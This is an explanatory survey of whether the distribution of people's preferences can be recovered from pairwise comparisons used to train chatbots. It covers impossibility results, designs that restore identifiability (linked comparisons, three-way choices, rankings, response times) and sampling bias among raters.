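Shirali and colleagues credit two earlier papers with versions of their result about the average. In the first, Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that people always choose the answer worth more to them. They showed that no algorithm that always returns the same scores for the same data can rank average preferences correctly for every population if it lacks the hidden context behind the comparisons. This holds even with unlimited comparisons of every pair because, as in the Pell Grant example, the choices do not show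 how strongly people feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the usual fitted score can misrank answers by average worth even if, in every pair, most people prefer the answer worth more on average, so majorities outvoting minorities with stronger feelings is not the only problem.

They find that the usual method does get the order right when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, given a mild technical condition. The difference between two answers then varies symmetrically around its average across people, so the majority prefers the answer with the higher average. The population with a 65% majority doesn't meet these conditions, since each member's lead for A is either about 4.4 points above the average lead or about 8.1 points below it.

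The second earlier result, from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), allows for Bradley–Terry errors. In one population, everybody favours B by 0.69 points, so A gets a third of the choices. In another, half the people favour B by 10 points and the other half favour A by just under 0.69. A again gets a third of the choices, because the second half choose it two thirds of the time and the first half almost never do. B's average lead is 0.69 points in the first population and about 4.65 in the second. Raising the 10 widens the gap between these averages without limit, so no algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed distance of the true average. B leads on average in both populations, so this example doesn't show that the choices can hide which option is ahead.

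Shirali and colleagues extend the result about rankings to any continuous model of choice, meaning one in which a small change in reward changes the probability of a choice only slightly. According to their Proposition 5.1, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information about the raters whenever there are at least two answers and at least two types of people.

Their definition of "learnable" requires only that an algorithm find the right ranking with a probability that beats guessing by some fixed margin. The number of comparisons it needs may depend on the average rewards, but not on how individual people's rewards vary around those averages.

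They prove the proposition in three ways. The simplest concentrates the same average preference in fewer and fewer people. If everyone favours A by half a point, A gets 62% of choices. If 1% of people favour A by 50 points and the rest are indifferent, the average is still half a point, but A gets only 50.5%. Shrinking the group further while strengthening its preference brings the data arbitrarily close to coin flips. The same would happen if the average favoured B. An algorithm that beat guessing would therefore have to rank A first more than half the time and B first more than half the time when given the same coin-flip data, which is impossible.

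Another proof uses Arrow's theorem, which shows that a voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions only by copying a single voter. If an algorithm could learn the average ranking from comparisons, running it separately on each pair of answers would give a voting rule that ignores the third answer when ranking the other two and still almost always produces a consistent ranking. A stronger version of Arrow's theorem implies that such a rule must nearly always copy one voter, which an average does not do.

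The first proof shows that no fixed number of comparisons is enough, but not whether unlimited data would be. The remaining proof, which builds on Procaccia and colleagues' construction, constructs different populations that produce exactly the same data. For example, suppose four groups of equal size choose A over B 97%, 37%, 33% and 33% of the time. Overall, A is chosen 50% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the groups' leads for A are about 3.37, −0.55, −0.69 and −0.69 points, so A is ahead by about 0.36 on average. Swapping the names of the two answers gives a population in which B is ahead by the same amount, and A is still chosen 50% of the time.

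Disagreement can be measured by the variance across people in how much they favour one answer over another. Shirali and colleagues wanted this variance in order to correct direct preference optimisation for differences between raters, but they prove in Proposition 5.2 that no M-estimator can estimate it consistently from anonymous data. An M-estimator chooses the estimate with the lowest total loss over the data points. This class includes most practical ways of training a model.

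The proof assumes that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the same source. Under that assumption, as the data grow, the pairwise shares become the only feature of people's preferences that affects the average loss. Two populations with the same shares therefore produce the same estimate, even if their variances differ. In the two populations with a 60% share, the standard deviation of people's leads is zero in one and about 6 points in the other.

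For those two populations, the restriction to M-estimators is unnecessary. If each comparison comes from a new rater, any given dataset is equally likely under either population, so no method could tell them apart.

All these theorems concern the worst case, and anonymous comparisons can still be a good guide to the average in a particular population. Shirali and colleagues tested this by relabelling a set of chatbot conversations with the choices of three simulated types of people, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the anonymous choices agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with only 67.4% for direct preference optimisation. The researchers could calculate these figures only because they had written the rewards themselves, so a developer with real anonymous data could not run the same check.

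### Treating two people as one

A method can also fail because it wrongly assumes that all the comparisons come from one kind of person. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two people, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee. Each time, the experimenter picks one person at random, serves them two coffees at random temperatures, and records the choice but not who made it.

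For many pairs of temperatures, the two tasters' strong preferences nearly cancel out, so each temperature wins close to 50% of the recorded comparisons. In a simulation, a model that assumed a single taster learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither taster enjoyed.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with language. They simulated one rater who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50. A model trained on their combined choices produced medium-length sentences much more often than the model representing either rater did. A model trained on the choices of a single rater who liked both short and long sentences correctly produced both.

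In the coffee example, the anonymous data were enough for Dumoulin and colleagues to separate the two tasters' preferences, using a model that allowed for two tasters. The same approach failed on the sentences. A model with the right structure can therefore sometimes recover information that a simpler model loses, but that structure comes from the researcher's assumptions.

### What pairwise shares still reveal

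Pairwise shares limit which distributions are possible. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, at least 60% must prefer A to C, because the 20% who don't prefer A to B and the 20% who don't prefer B to C make up at most 40% of people. Shares that break this rule cannot come from a population whose members have consistent rankings and choose without error.

Pairwise shares also limit how many people can rank an answer first. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other answer, so their share of the population cannot exceed A's smallest pairwise share. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C, at most 55% can rank A first.

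Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They call a list of first-choice shares feasible if some population of rankings has those first-choice shares and produces the observed pairwise shares. To find the feasible lists, they group people by favourite answer. Everyone in a group prefers the same answer to all others, but they may disagree about the rest. A list is feasible if the groups' pairwise shares, weighted by group size, can add up to the observed ones.

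The exact set is hard to compute when there are many answers, so Kim and colleagues use the simple limits. The first-choice shares must sum to one, and no answer's first-choice share may exceed its smallest pairwise share.

In the example with A, B and C, every pairwise share is 50%, so no answer can be the favourite of more than half the people. With three answers, every list of first-choice shares that respects these limits is feasible. Giving each ranking a frequency of one half minus the first-choice share of its middle answer produces a population with those shares.

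For first-choice shares of 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C, this recipe gives:

| Rankings | Frequency of each |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 15% |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 30% |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 5% |

Each ranking is as common as its reverse, so every pair of answers still divides the population equally. The feasible lists form a triangle. At each corner, two answers are each the favourite of half the people, and the third is nobody's favourite. The polarised population is at one corner and the mixed population at the centre.

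Less even shares can narrow the range. In another example from Kim and colleagues, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. At most a third can rank B first and at most a third C, so between one third and two thirds must rank A first, and both extremes are possible. If 90% preferred A to B and 95% preferred A to C, between 85% and 90% would rank A first.

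The limits are therefore most informative when people nearly agree, which is also when a designer least needs to know the distribution. By contrast, if there are ten answers and every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, a given answer could be the favourite of 10% of people, as could each of the other nine, or it could be the favourite of half the people and the least favourite of the other half.

Kim and colleagues tested their approach on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The upper limit on a film's first-choice share averaged 18.9%, which they consider a meaningfully tight estimate. But with 20 films the true shares must average 5%, and the limits averaged nearly four times that. The limits can rule out a claim that a particular film is most people's favourite, but they are too loose to estimate the distribution. Kim and colleagues instead use them to decide how often a model should give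 each answer when the true shares are unknown.

With four or more answers, the simple limits can also allow lists that no population could produce. Kim and colleagues trace this to their assumption that everyone has a complete, consistent ranking. The limits would be exact if people could have cyclic preferences among the answers below their favourite.

Errors in people's choices are a more serious problem because they can make the limits wrong. If everyone's favourite is A but people pick it only 90% of the time, A's pairwise shares are 90% even though its first-choice share is 100%. An analyst who assumed the choices contained no errors would wrongly conclude that some people preferred another answer.

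## What extra structure or data make the distribution recoverable?

An analyst who knows the criteria raters use, and how each answer scores on them, can often recover the distribution of preferences when pairwise shares alone are not enough. One comparison per rater can then suffice, even in anonymous data, as long as different raters answer different questions.

### Each question sets a threshold

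Take two answers, one more candid and the other more cautious. Let a be the candid answer's lead on candour and b its shortfall on caution. A rater who puts weight w on candour gains wa by choosing the candid answer and gives up (1 − w)b. They prefer it if wa > (1 − w)b, which rearranges to

w > t, where t = b/(a + b)

For the blunt and guarded answers about the business plan, a and b are both 1, so t is 0.5. For the blunt and middling answers, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, so t is 0.6.

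One choice shows only which side of t a rater's weight lies on. But the share of raters who choose the candid answer is the share of people with w above t, and the analyst can vary t by changing the answers. Suppose an analyst divides the raters at random into three groups and asks each group a different question:

| Candour gained | Caution lost | Threshold t | Share choosing the candid answer |
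|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 10% |

If 80% of people have a weight above 0.25, 50% have a weight above 0.5, and 10% have a weight above 0.75, then 20% are below 0.25, 30% are between 0.25 and 0.5, and 40% are between 0.5 and 0.75. Even if each person answers only one question, more thresholds give narrower intervals, and unlimited raters at every threshold from 0 to 1 would determine the whole distribution.

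The subtraction compares different people, so it works only if the groups have similar weights. Random assignment ensures this, but if raters choose their own questions, the groups might differ.

This method easily separates the clustered population from the split one. At a threshold of 0.25, everyone in the clustered population picks the candid answer, but only half of the split population does.

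It also works on the chatbot's slider, where people prefer whichever setting is closer to their own weight. Someone choosing between settings of 0.2 and 0.6 reveals whether their weight is above 0.4, the midpoint. Psychologists call a person's favourite setting their ideal point. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) poses the problem of learning how ideal points are distributed when each person answers too few questions to locate their own.

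Fine detail requires many raters, however. With 1,000 raters per question, the 30% estimate above has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Spreading the same 3,000 raters over 20 thresholds would leave 150 for each. An average interval would then contain about 5% of people, but the standard error near the middle of the distribution would be almost 6 points. The analyst must accept wide intervals, find more raters, or assume that the distribution is smooth.

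### More than two criteria

With three criteria, each set of weights is a point in a triangle whose corners represent people who care about only one criterion. Each comparison divides the triangle with a straight line, and a rater's choice shows which side their point is on. With more criteria, the line becomes a flat surface that divides the space of weights into two half-spaces.

To find out how many people put more than 0.3 on candour, for example, an analyst could offer an answer that gains 0.7 in candour and loses 0.3 in both caution and brevity. But learning the distribution of each weight separately isn't enough. Consider two populations, each made up of three equally common types:

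| | Candour | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Population 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In both populations, a third of people give candour a weight of 0.5, a third 0.3 and a third 0.2, and the same is true of caution and brevity. But the people who care most about candour care second most about caution in Population 1 and about brevity in Population 2. A question that trades candour against an equal amount of caution distinguishes the populations, because two thirds of Population 1 choose the candid answer and only one third of Population 2 do.

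Lines that run in one direction across the triangle reveal the distribution of one weighted combination of the criteria. Asking about every such combination is enough to recover the joint distribution, because a theorem that Cramér and Wold published in 1936 shows that the distributions of all the combinations determine it.

Economists call weights that vary across people random coefficients. Ichimura and Thompson used the Cramér–Wold theorem to study them in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (1998), and Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, later gave a simpler estimator. Their conditions for recovering the distribution from one choice per person are:

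- People's weights are independent of the questions they face.
- The questions vary in every direction and over the full range, which rules out a short, fixed list.
- Everyone's weights lie in a single half-space. It is enough, for instance, that everyone values one particular criterion positively.

The half-space condition is needed because opposite tastes cancel out. If one person wants candour and dislikes caution, and another wants exactly the reverse, they always make opposite choices. Together they add one vote to each side of every question, just as any other pair of opposites would. The shares therefore reveal only how many more people hold each set of tastes than hold its exact opposite. If nobody holds the opposite of a given set, that difference is the number of people who hold the set.

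Non-negative weights always satisfy the condition. A population in which some people like long answers and others dislike them also satisfies it, provided that everyone prefers accurate answers and the questions compare answers that differ in accuracy as well as length. An analyst could then measure how much accuracy people would give up for a longer or shorter answer.

Gautier and Kitamura warn that the problem is "ill-posed", meaning that very different distributions can produce almost identical shares of answers. Their estimator smooths the distribution and adds finer detail only as the sample grows. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) calls wide variation in the questions the most crucial condition for identification, but says that less variation can be enough if extreme coefficients are sufficiently rare.

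### When raters make mistakes

If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with weight w picks the candid answer with probability

1/(1 + exp(−s(a + b)(w − t)))

where s measures how reliably raters respond to differences between answers. Suppose everyone has a weight of exactly 0.5, and s(a + b) is 10 for every question. The shares choosing the candid answer at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are then about 92%, 50% and 8%. As with the slider, noise looks like disagreement: an analyst who ignored errors would put 8% of people below 0.25 and another 8% above 0.75.

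In effect, the shares trace the distribution of w plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.8/(s(a + b)), or 0.18 here. These three shares alone can't determine the size of that error.

Asking each person the same question twice can make the distribution recoverable. At a threshold of 0.5, half of the people in this unanimous population would reverse their answer the second time, whereas nobody would in an error-free population with real disagreement. This assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and repeat it.

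Another approach is to assume a formula for the errors and vary the size of the difference between the answers. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, studied choices between options that are nearly tied. If z is a person's lead for an answer on the Bradley–Terry scale, and E means the average across people, the answer's share is approximately

1/2 + E[z]/4 − E[z³]/48 + …

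The averages of z² and every other even power are missing, so comparisons reveal the mean lead but not directly its variance. Bajari and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people's coefficients on different criteria are statistically independent. Weights that vary but must sum to one cannot be independent.

Restricting weights to be non-negative can also make the distribution recoverable. The odd powers determine how many more people hold each set of tastes than hold its opposite, and with non-negative weights nobody holds the opposite. So comparisons with errors can still identify the whole distribution, and s as well, if the questions vary enough and the errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

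In practice, an analyst can use a grid of candidate weights, as Dong and Zeng do. Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions*, point out that with a finite number of types, each predicted share is a weighted average of the types' choice probabilities. Suppose the possible weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and s(a + b) is again 10:

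| Threshold | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 92% | 100% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 98% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 8% | 82% | 20% |

A population with 30%, 50% and 20% of people at the three weights produces these observed shares. Ordinary linear regression, restricted to nonnegative percentages, can find those percentages. Unlike nearest-point matching, it doesn't require assigning individual raters to types.

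### Two comparisons from the same rater

Sometimes no criterion is valued by everyone, or the analyst can't be sure that one is. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) allows the weights on criteria to be positive or negative, so people can have exactly opposite tastes. It assumes that each answer's scores are known, that a person's utility is linear in those scores, and that the analyst can find a pair of answers whose scores differ in any chosen direction.

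They prove that one comparison per person is then enough to find the population's mean weights. The analyst picks each question's direction at random. For each person, the average of the directions they would say yes to points towards their tastes. Averaging over people and multiplying by a known constant gives the mean.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for anonymous data, because Ge and colleagues scale everyone's weights to the same length. A small group therefore can't have preferences a hundred times stronger than everyone else's. The scaling is an ethical choice as well as a technical one, since it treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall.

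One comparison per person isn't enough to estimate the variance, though. If half the people have one set of tastes and half have the opposite, every question splits them 50–50, whatever those tastes are.

Two comparisons solve this if the analyst knows that they came from the same person. Estimating the variance of people's weights works the same way. Multiplying the measured weights of two strangers and averaging over many pairs gives the square of the mean weight. Multiplying two measurements of the same person's weight and averaging over many people gives the mean of the squared weight. Subtracting the first result from the second gives the variance.

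Ge and colleagues prove that two linked comparisons identify the entire distribution. Single comparisons reveal the average of any product of an odd number of weights. The analyst can split any product of an even number of weights into two products that each have an odd number, and measure one with each comparison. The number of people needed to estimate any average grows only polynomially with the number of criteria and the precision required.

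A single comparison is also enough if raters say whether their preference is strong. Their answers then distinguish a population in which half strongly favour each answer from one in which everyone is nearly indifferent. This works for almost any cut-off between strong and weak preferences, but everyone must use the same one. A rater who calls every preference strong would appear to have more extreme tastes than they do.

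Linking comparisons helps much less when the criteria are unknown. With four answers, describing a population's distribution of rankings takes 23 numbers. The six pairwise shares and the 15 ways of linking two comparisons supply at most 21, which is too few to determine the distribution in general.

Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons more modestly, to estimate how much people disagree about a pair of answers. They train a model to predict the probability J that one person makes two particular choices. Let J₁ be the probability that someone would choose A over B twice, and J₂ the probability that they would choose A once and B once, in that order. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, then J₁ is the average of p², and J₁ + J₂ is the average of p. The variance of p is therefore

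J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

Linking each person's repeated choices distinguishes the two populations in which A gets 60% of the choices, which anonymous data cannot do. If everyone chooses A 60% of the time, a person asked twice picks A both times in 36% of cases. If 65% of people favour A and 35% strongly favour B, the figure is 55%.

Shirali and colleagues then convert the variance of p into a variance of leads by dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average lead. They take the average lead from the model they are training. This approximation works best when disagreement is small. In the divided population, it gives a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, but the true value is about 6.

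They tested the resulting correction to direct preference optimisation in a small simulation with 40 numbered prompts and 40 numbered responses, in which three equally common types of people preferred different responses. The policy with the highest average reward favoured the responses on either side of the middle, and so did the corrected version. Ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured the middle response.

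Their test on relabelled chatbot conversations was more demanding, because all three simulated types had to judge each pair of answers. They kept sampling the types' choices until all three agreed, then trained on the agreed choice. Agreement with the true average reward was 4.3 percentage points higher than with training on anonymous choices for both methods, reaching 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for direct preference optimisation.

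Unanimous choices reveal the average because the groups' odds of choosing A over B multiply. In the earlier example of four equal groups, A wins half of the individual choices but leads by 0.36 points on average. All four groups agree on A about 4.2 times as often as they agree on B. The natural logarithm of 4.2 is about 1.44, and dividing that by the four groups gives the average lead of 0.36.

The drawback is that the four groups agree less than 5% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every disagreement. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results. This uses all the data but requires knowing each rater's type.

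### Three-way choices

Asking people to choose the best of three answers can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the people favour A over both B and C by 2 points, and the other half disfavour it by 2 points. In a comparison with B, A gets 50% of the choices, the same as if everyone were indifferent. In a three-way choice, A's supporters pick it 79% of the time and its opponents 6% of the time, for an average of 43%, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

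In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, A's share when the answers are nearly tied is approximately

1/3 + 2E[z]/9 + E[z²]/27 + …

The average of z² now appears, so the choices give direct information about the spread. Bajari and colleagues prove that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution, even if weights are negative or dependent on each other. The published version, *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012), stresses that the options' characteristics need to vary only locally.

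*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies this result to language models. It requires known scores and the assumed error formula. It also requires that the answers vary on every criterion, that weights be independent of the questions, and that extreme weights not be too common. Weights between 0 and 1 always meet the last condition.

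They conclude that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset. Their proof uses a population with exactly opposite tastes, so it doesn't apply to populations where everyone's weights are non-negative, or where people all value at least one criterion.

The experiment used the same kind of population, with simulated users of three personalities making up 30%, 30% and 40% of the total. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Each user chose once between phrases that had known scores on personality traits. An algorithm then alternated between estimating how likely each user was to belong to each group and training a separate model for each group. The table shows how often the best of these models predicted each personality's choices.

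| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Comparisons | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Comparisons, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, but the results were still far below what was possible with known personalities. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in any three-way choice rather than from identifiability. The experiment measured predictions, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm recovered the groups' sizes.

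### Longer rankings

Raters can also rank several answers at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. A mixture of Plackett–Luce models describes a population of several groups, each with its own scores.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier result that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of m answers if m ≤ 2k − 1. Distinguishing two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four answers, and distinguishing twelve would require at least 24. The paper illustrates this with the same two four-answer populations, which produce identical choices from every menu but can be distinguished by full rankings of all four answers.

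The limit on mixtures applies to a single set of answers, to which each group may assign any scores. It is consistent with the finding that three-way choices can identify any distribution, because Chidambaram and colleagues know the answers' scores on each criterion and can ask about many different sets of answers.

Few people would rank 24 chatbot answers, so Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings artificially. They generate extra answers with an untuned model and assume that raters would have placed all of them below the answers they ranked. They prove that this makes the mixture identifiable if there are at least k extra answers with distinct scores in every group.

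But the extra answers contain no new human judgments, so any added ability to recover the distribution comes from the assumption. When Li and colleagues checked the assumption with a trained ranking model, about 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones.

In one test, the method had to identify whether each ranking of four answers was based on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. It was right 70.9% of the time, while three methods based on mixtures of Bradley–Terry models were right about 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. On comparisons from 12 synthetic user profiles, it scored 57.1%, compared with 18% to 20% for the other methods.

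The padding seems to explain only part of this. On the four criteria, the full method predicted 75.0% of pairwise orderings correctly. Without the generated answers, it got 70.7% right, compared with 58% to 61% for the Bradley–Terry mixtures. Four groups ranking four answers should be unidentifiable, but the theorem doesn't cover patterns that recur across thousands of prompts, which a language model can also learn from.

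Neither dataset shows whether the method can recover groups of real people, because the groups were criteria in one and invented profiles in the other.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average preference from anonymous comparisons.

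Methods that use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a rater's impression of two answers wanders randomly but drifts towards the one they prefer, faster when the preference is stronger. The rater chooses an answer when the impression reaches that answer's boundary. Without response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose an indifferent rater takes ten seconds on average. In the population where everyone favours A by 0.405 points, raters take about 9.9 seconds on average to choose either answer. In the population with a 65% majority for A and a strongly opposed minority, raters take about 6.8 seconds when they choose A and only about 2.6 when they choose B. Both populations choose A 60% of the time, but the speed of the choices for B shows how strong the minority's preferences are.

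Echenique and colleagues count each choice of A as positive and each choice of B as negative, and give faster choices more weight. They derive a weighting that makes the average weighted choice equal the population's mean preference, whatever the distribution. The weighting depends on the position of the boundary, which they estimate from the frequency of very fast responses. When each answer's scores on a set of criteria are known, a regression on the weighted choices gives the mean weight people place on each criterion.

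This provides the mean preference but not the distribution around it. The method also assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they are equally careful. If they aren't, a cautious rater with strong preferences could look like an indifferent one. With chatbot answers, raters would spend much of the recorded time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time that isn't spent deciding.

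A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the estimated mean was about 3.6 degrees from the target when the method used response times and about 6.5 degrees when it didn't. Both errors are small, so response times helped only modestly here. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record response times.

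### What each design identifies

The table assumes unlimited data and randomly assigned questions. "Known criteria" means that the analyst knows every answer's scores and can vary them enough.

| Data from each rater | Main assumptions | Pairwise shares | Mean | Variance | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Unknown criteria | Yes | No | No | No |
| One comparison | Known criteria, non-negative weights, known error formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
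| One comparison | Known criteria, opposite tastes possible, weights of equal overall length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One comparison marked strong or weak | As above, with a shared cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two linked comparisons | Known criteria, opposite tastes possible, weights of equal overall length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two linked comparisons | Unknown criteria, Bradley–Terry errors | Yes | Roughly | Roughly | No |
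| One three-way choice | Known criteria, known error formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One ranking of m answers | k groups, each following Plackett–Luce | Yes | Not assured if m ≤ 2k − 1 | Not assured if m ≤ 2k − 1 | No if m ≤ 2k − 1 |
| One timed comparison | Drift-diffusion choices, shared boundary | Yes | Yes | Not estimated | Not estimated |

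## Which people must be sampled?

All of these designs estimate the preferences of the people who answer the questions. A developer usually wants to know about a larger group (the target population), such as everyone who uses a chatbot or all the adults in a country.

Consistency proofs such as Dong and Zeng's treat the observed decisions as independent draws from some population. Whatever that population is, the proofs support the claim that the estimate approaches the distribution of weights among the kind of people who supply data. Unless the raters come from the target population, the proofs do not establish that this distribution matches the target's.

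Suppose the target is the split population, but the half who favour candour are three times as likely as the other half to volunteer as raters. Three quarters of the volunteers then have w = 0.9. Even when the proofs' conditions all hold, the estimate will approach 25% and 75% instead of 50% and 50%. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

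In general, let f(w) be the share of the target population with weight w, and let π(w) be the chance that such a person becomes a rater. The share of raters with weight w is then

g(w) = f(w)π(w) / Σᵥ f(v)π(v)

where the sum runs over every weight v in the population. The data reveal g, which equals f only if π is the same for people with different weights. If nothing is known about π, the data can't even narrow down f, because any distribution over the same weights would produce the observed g for some pattern of participation.

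### Conditions for describing the target population

Whoever ought to count, the developer has to name the target population before anyone can judge the sample. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Assistant use rises steeply with education and falls with age, so adjusting the sample to resemble all American adults would have made it look more like people who don't use AI.

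Zou instead estimated the makeup of the AI-using population. For each combination of age and education, she multiplied the census count of adults by the estimated share who use AI assistants. If two groups each have 10 million adults, and 60% of the first and 20% of the second use AI, the sample should include three times as many users from the first group as from the second.

Even "users" can mean several populations. People whose main assistant is Claude are 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini, so an estimate from one company's users may not suit another's. The developer also has to decide whether to count people or conversations, since counting conversations gives frequent users more weight.

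Every member of the target population needs some chance of becoming a rater, and the analyst has to know that chance or be able to model it. The chances need not be equal, because the analyst can weight each rater by the inverse of their chance of taking part. In the split population, giving each volunteer who prefers candour a third of the weight of each other volunteer would restore the 50–50 division. But weighting can't correct for the absence of people who had no chance of taking part, because the data include none of them.

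When the analyst has to model each person's chance of taking part, participation must be unrelated to preference after the adjustment. An analyst who adjusts for age, for example, has to assume that 60-year-olds who rate answers have the same distribution of weights as those who don't, and cannot test this assumption with the raters' data alone.

### How raters come to take part

Paid raters mostly come from online work platforms. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. In the United States and Britain, the researchers recruited samples matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not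 dominate.

PRISM is unusually careful, but it still has coverage gaps, meaning that some people could never have become raters. Its participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English and had signed up for paid online tasks. Kirk and colleagues report that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and that even the matched samples differed somewhat from recent census data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, adds that the dataset barely covers the Global South.

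Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, addressed the language gap with a dataset called Community Alignment. They hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour. Their figures show how it differs from PRISM and from HH, an older dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants:

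| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | None | US, Britain | All five countries |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

HH has about 1,470 comparisons per rater, so its size says little about how many people's preferences it contains.

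Zhang and colleagues call their subsets "balanced" and reserve "representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people, which the polling company YouGov also matched to each country's population by education and region. The distinction is useful, but neither kind of matching gives each citizen a known chance of inclusion. A sample could match the census on all these characteristics and still consist entirely of people who enjoy trying new software.

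Volunteers select themselves more freely. Anyone who visits Chatbot Arena can vote, and Chen and colleagues describe its voters as "a large and changing public", so the voting population may change from month to month. Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models on Arena votes and on PRISM ratings. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while some small open models did significantly better. Who voted may partly explain this, but PRISM's participants also discussed more controversial subjects, and Arena's visitors asked more about coding and other tasks.

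Even when the target population is a deployed chatbot's users, a developer who learns from their feedback hears only from those who choose to give it. If the target also includes possible future users, the sample misses people who tried the chatbot and left, perhaps because they disliked its answers. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. She interprets this as trust earned through use, but the gap would look much the same if people who already trusted Claude chose to use it. In either case, a survey of users alone would miss the difference between users and non-users.

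Some people also drop out after recruitment. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants two years later. If people who found the models disappointing are less likely to return, the later sample will be more favourable to them than the original.

### Why a million raters can be worth 200

A very slight link between preference and participation can do a surprising amount of damage. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for it. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of a population prefers the cautious one of two answers. The error is the share among raters minus the share in the population, and it equals

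error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

- N is the size of the population and n is the number of raters. The square root shrinks as the data cover more of the population and reaches zero when they cover everyone.
- σ is the standard deviation of the preference across the population, counting it as 1 for people who prefer the cautious answer and 0 for everyone else. It is largest, at 0.5, when people divide evenly.
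- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having that preference and being in the data. It is positive if people who prefer caution are more likely to take part, and zero if they are exactly as likely as everyone else.

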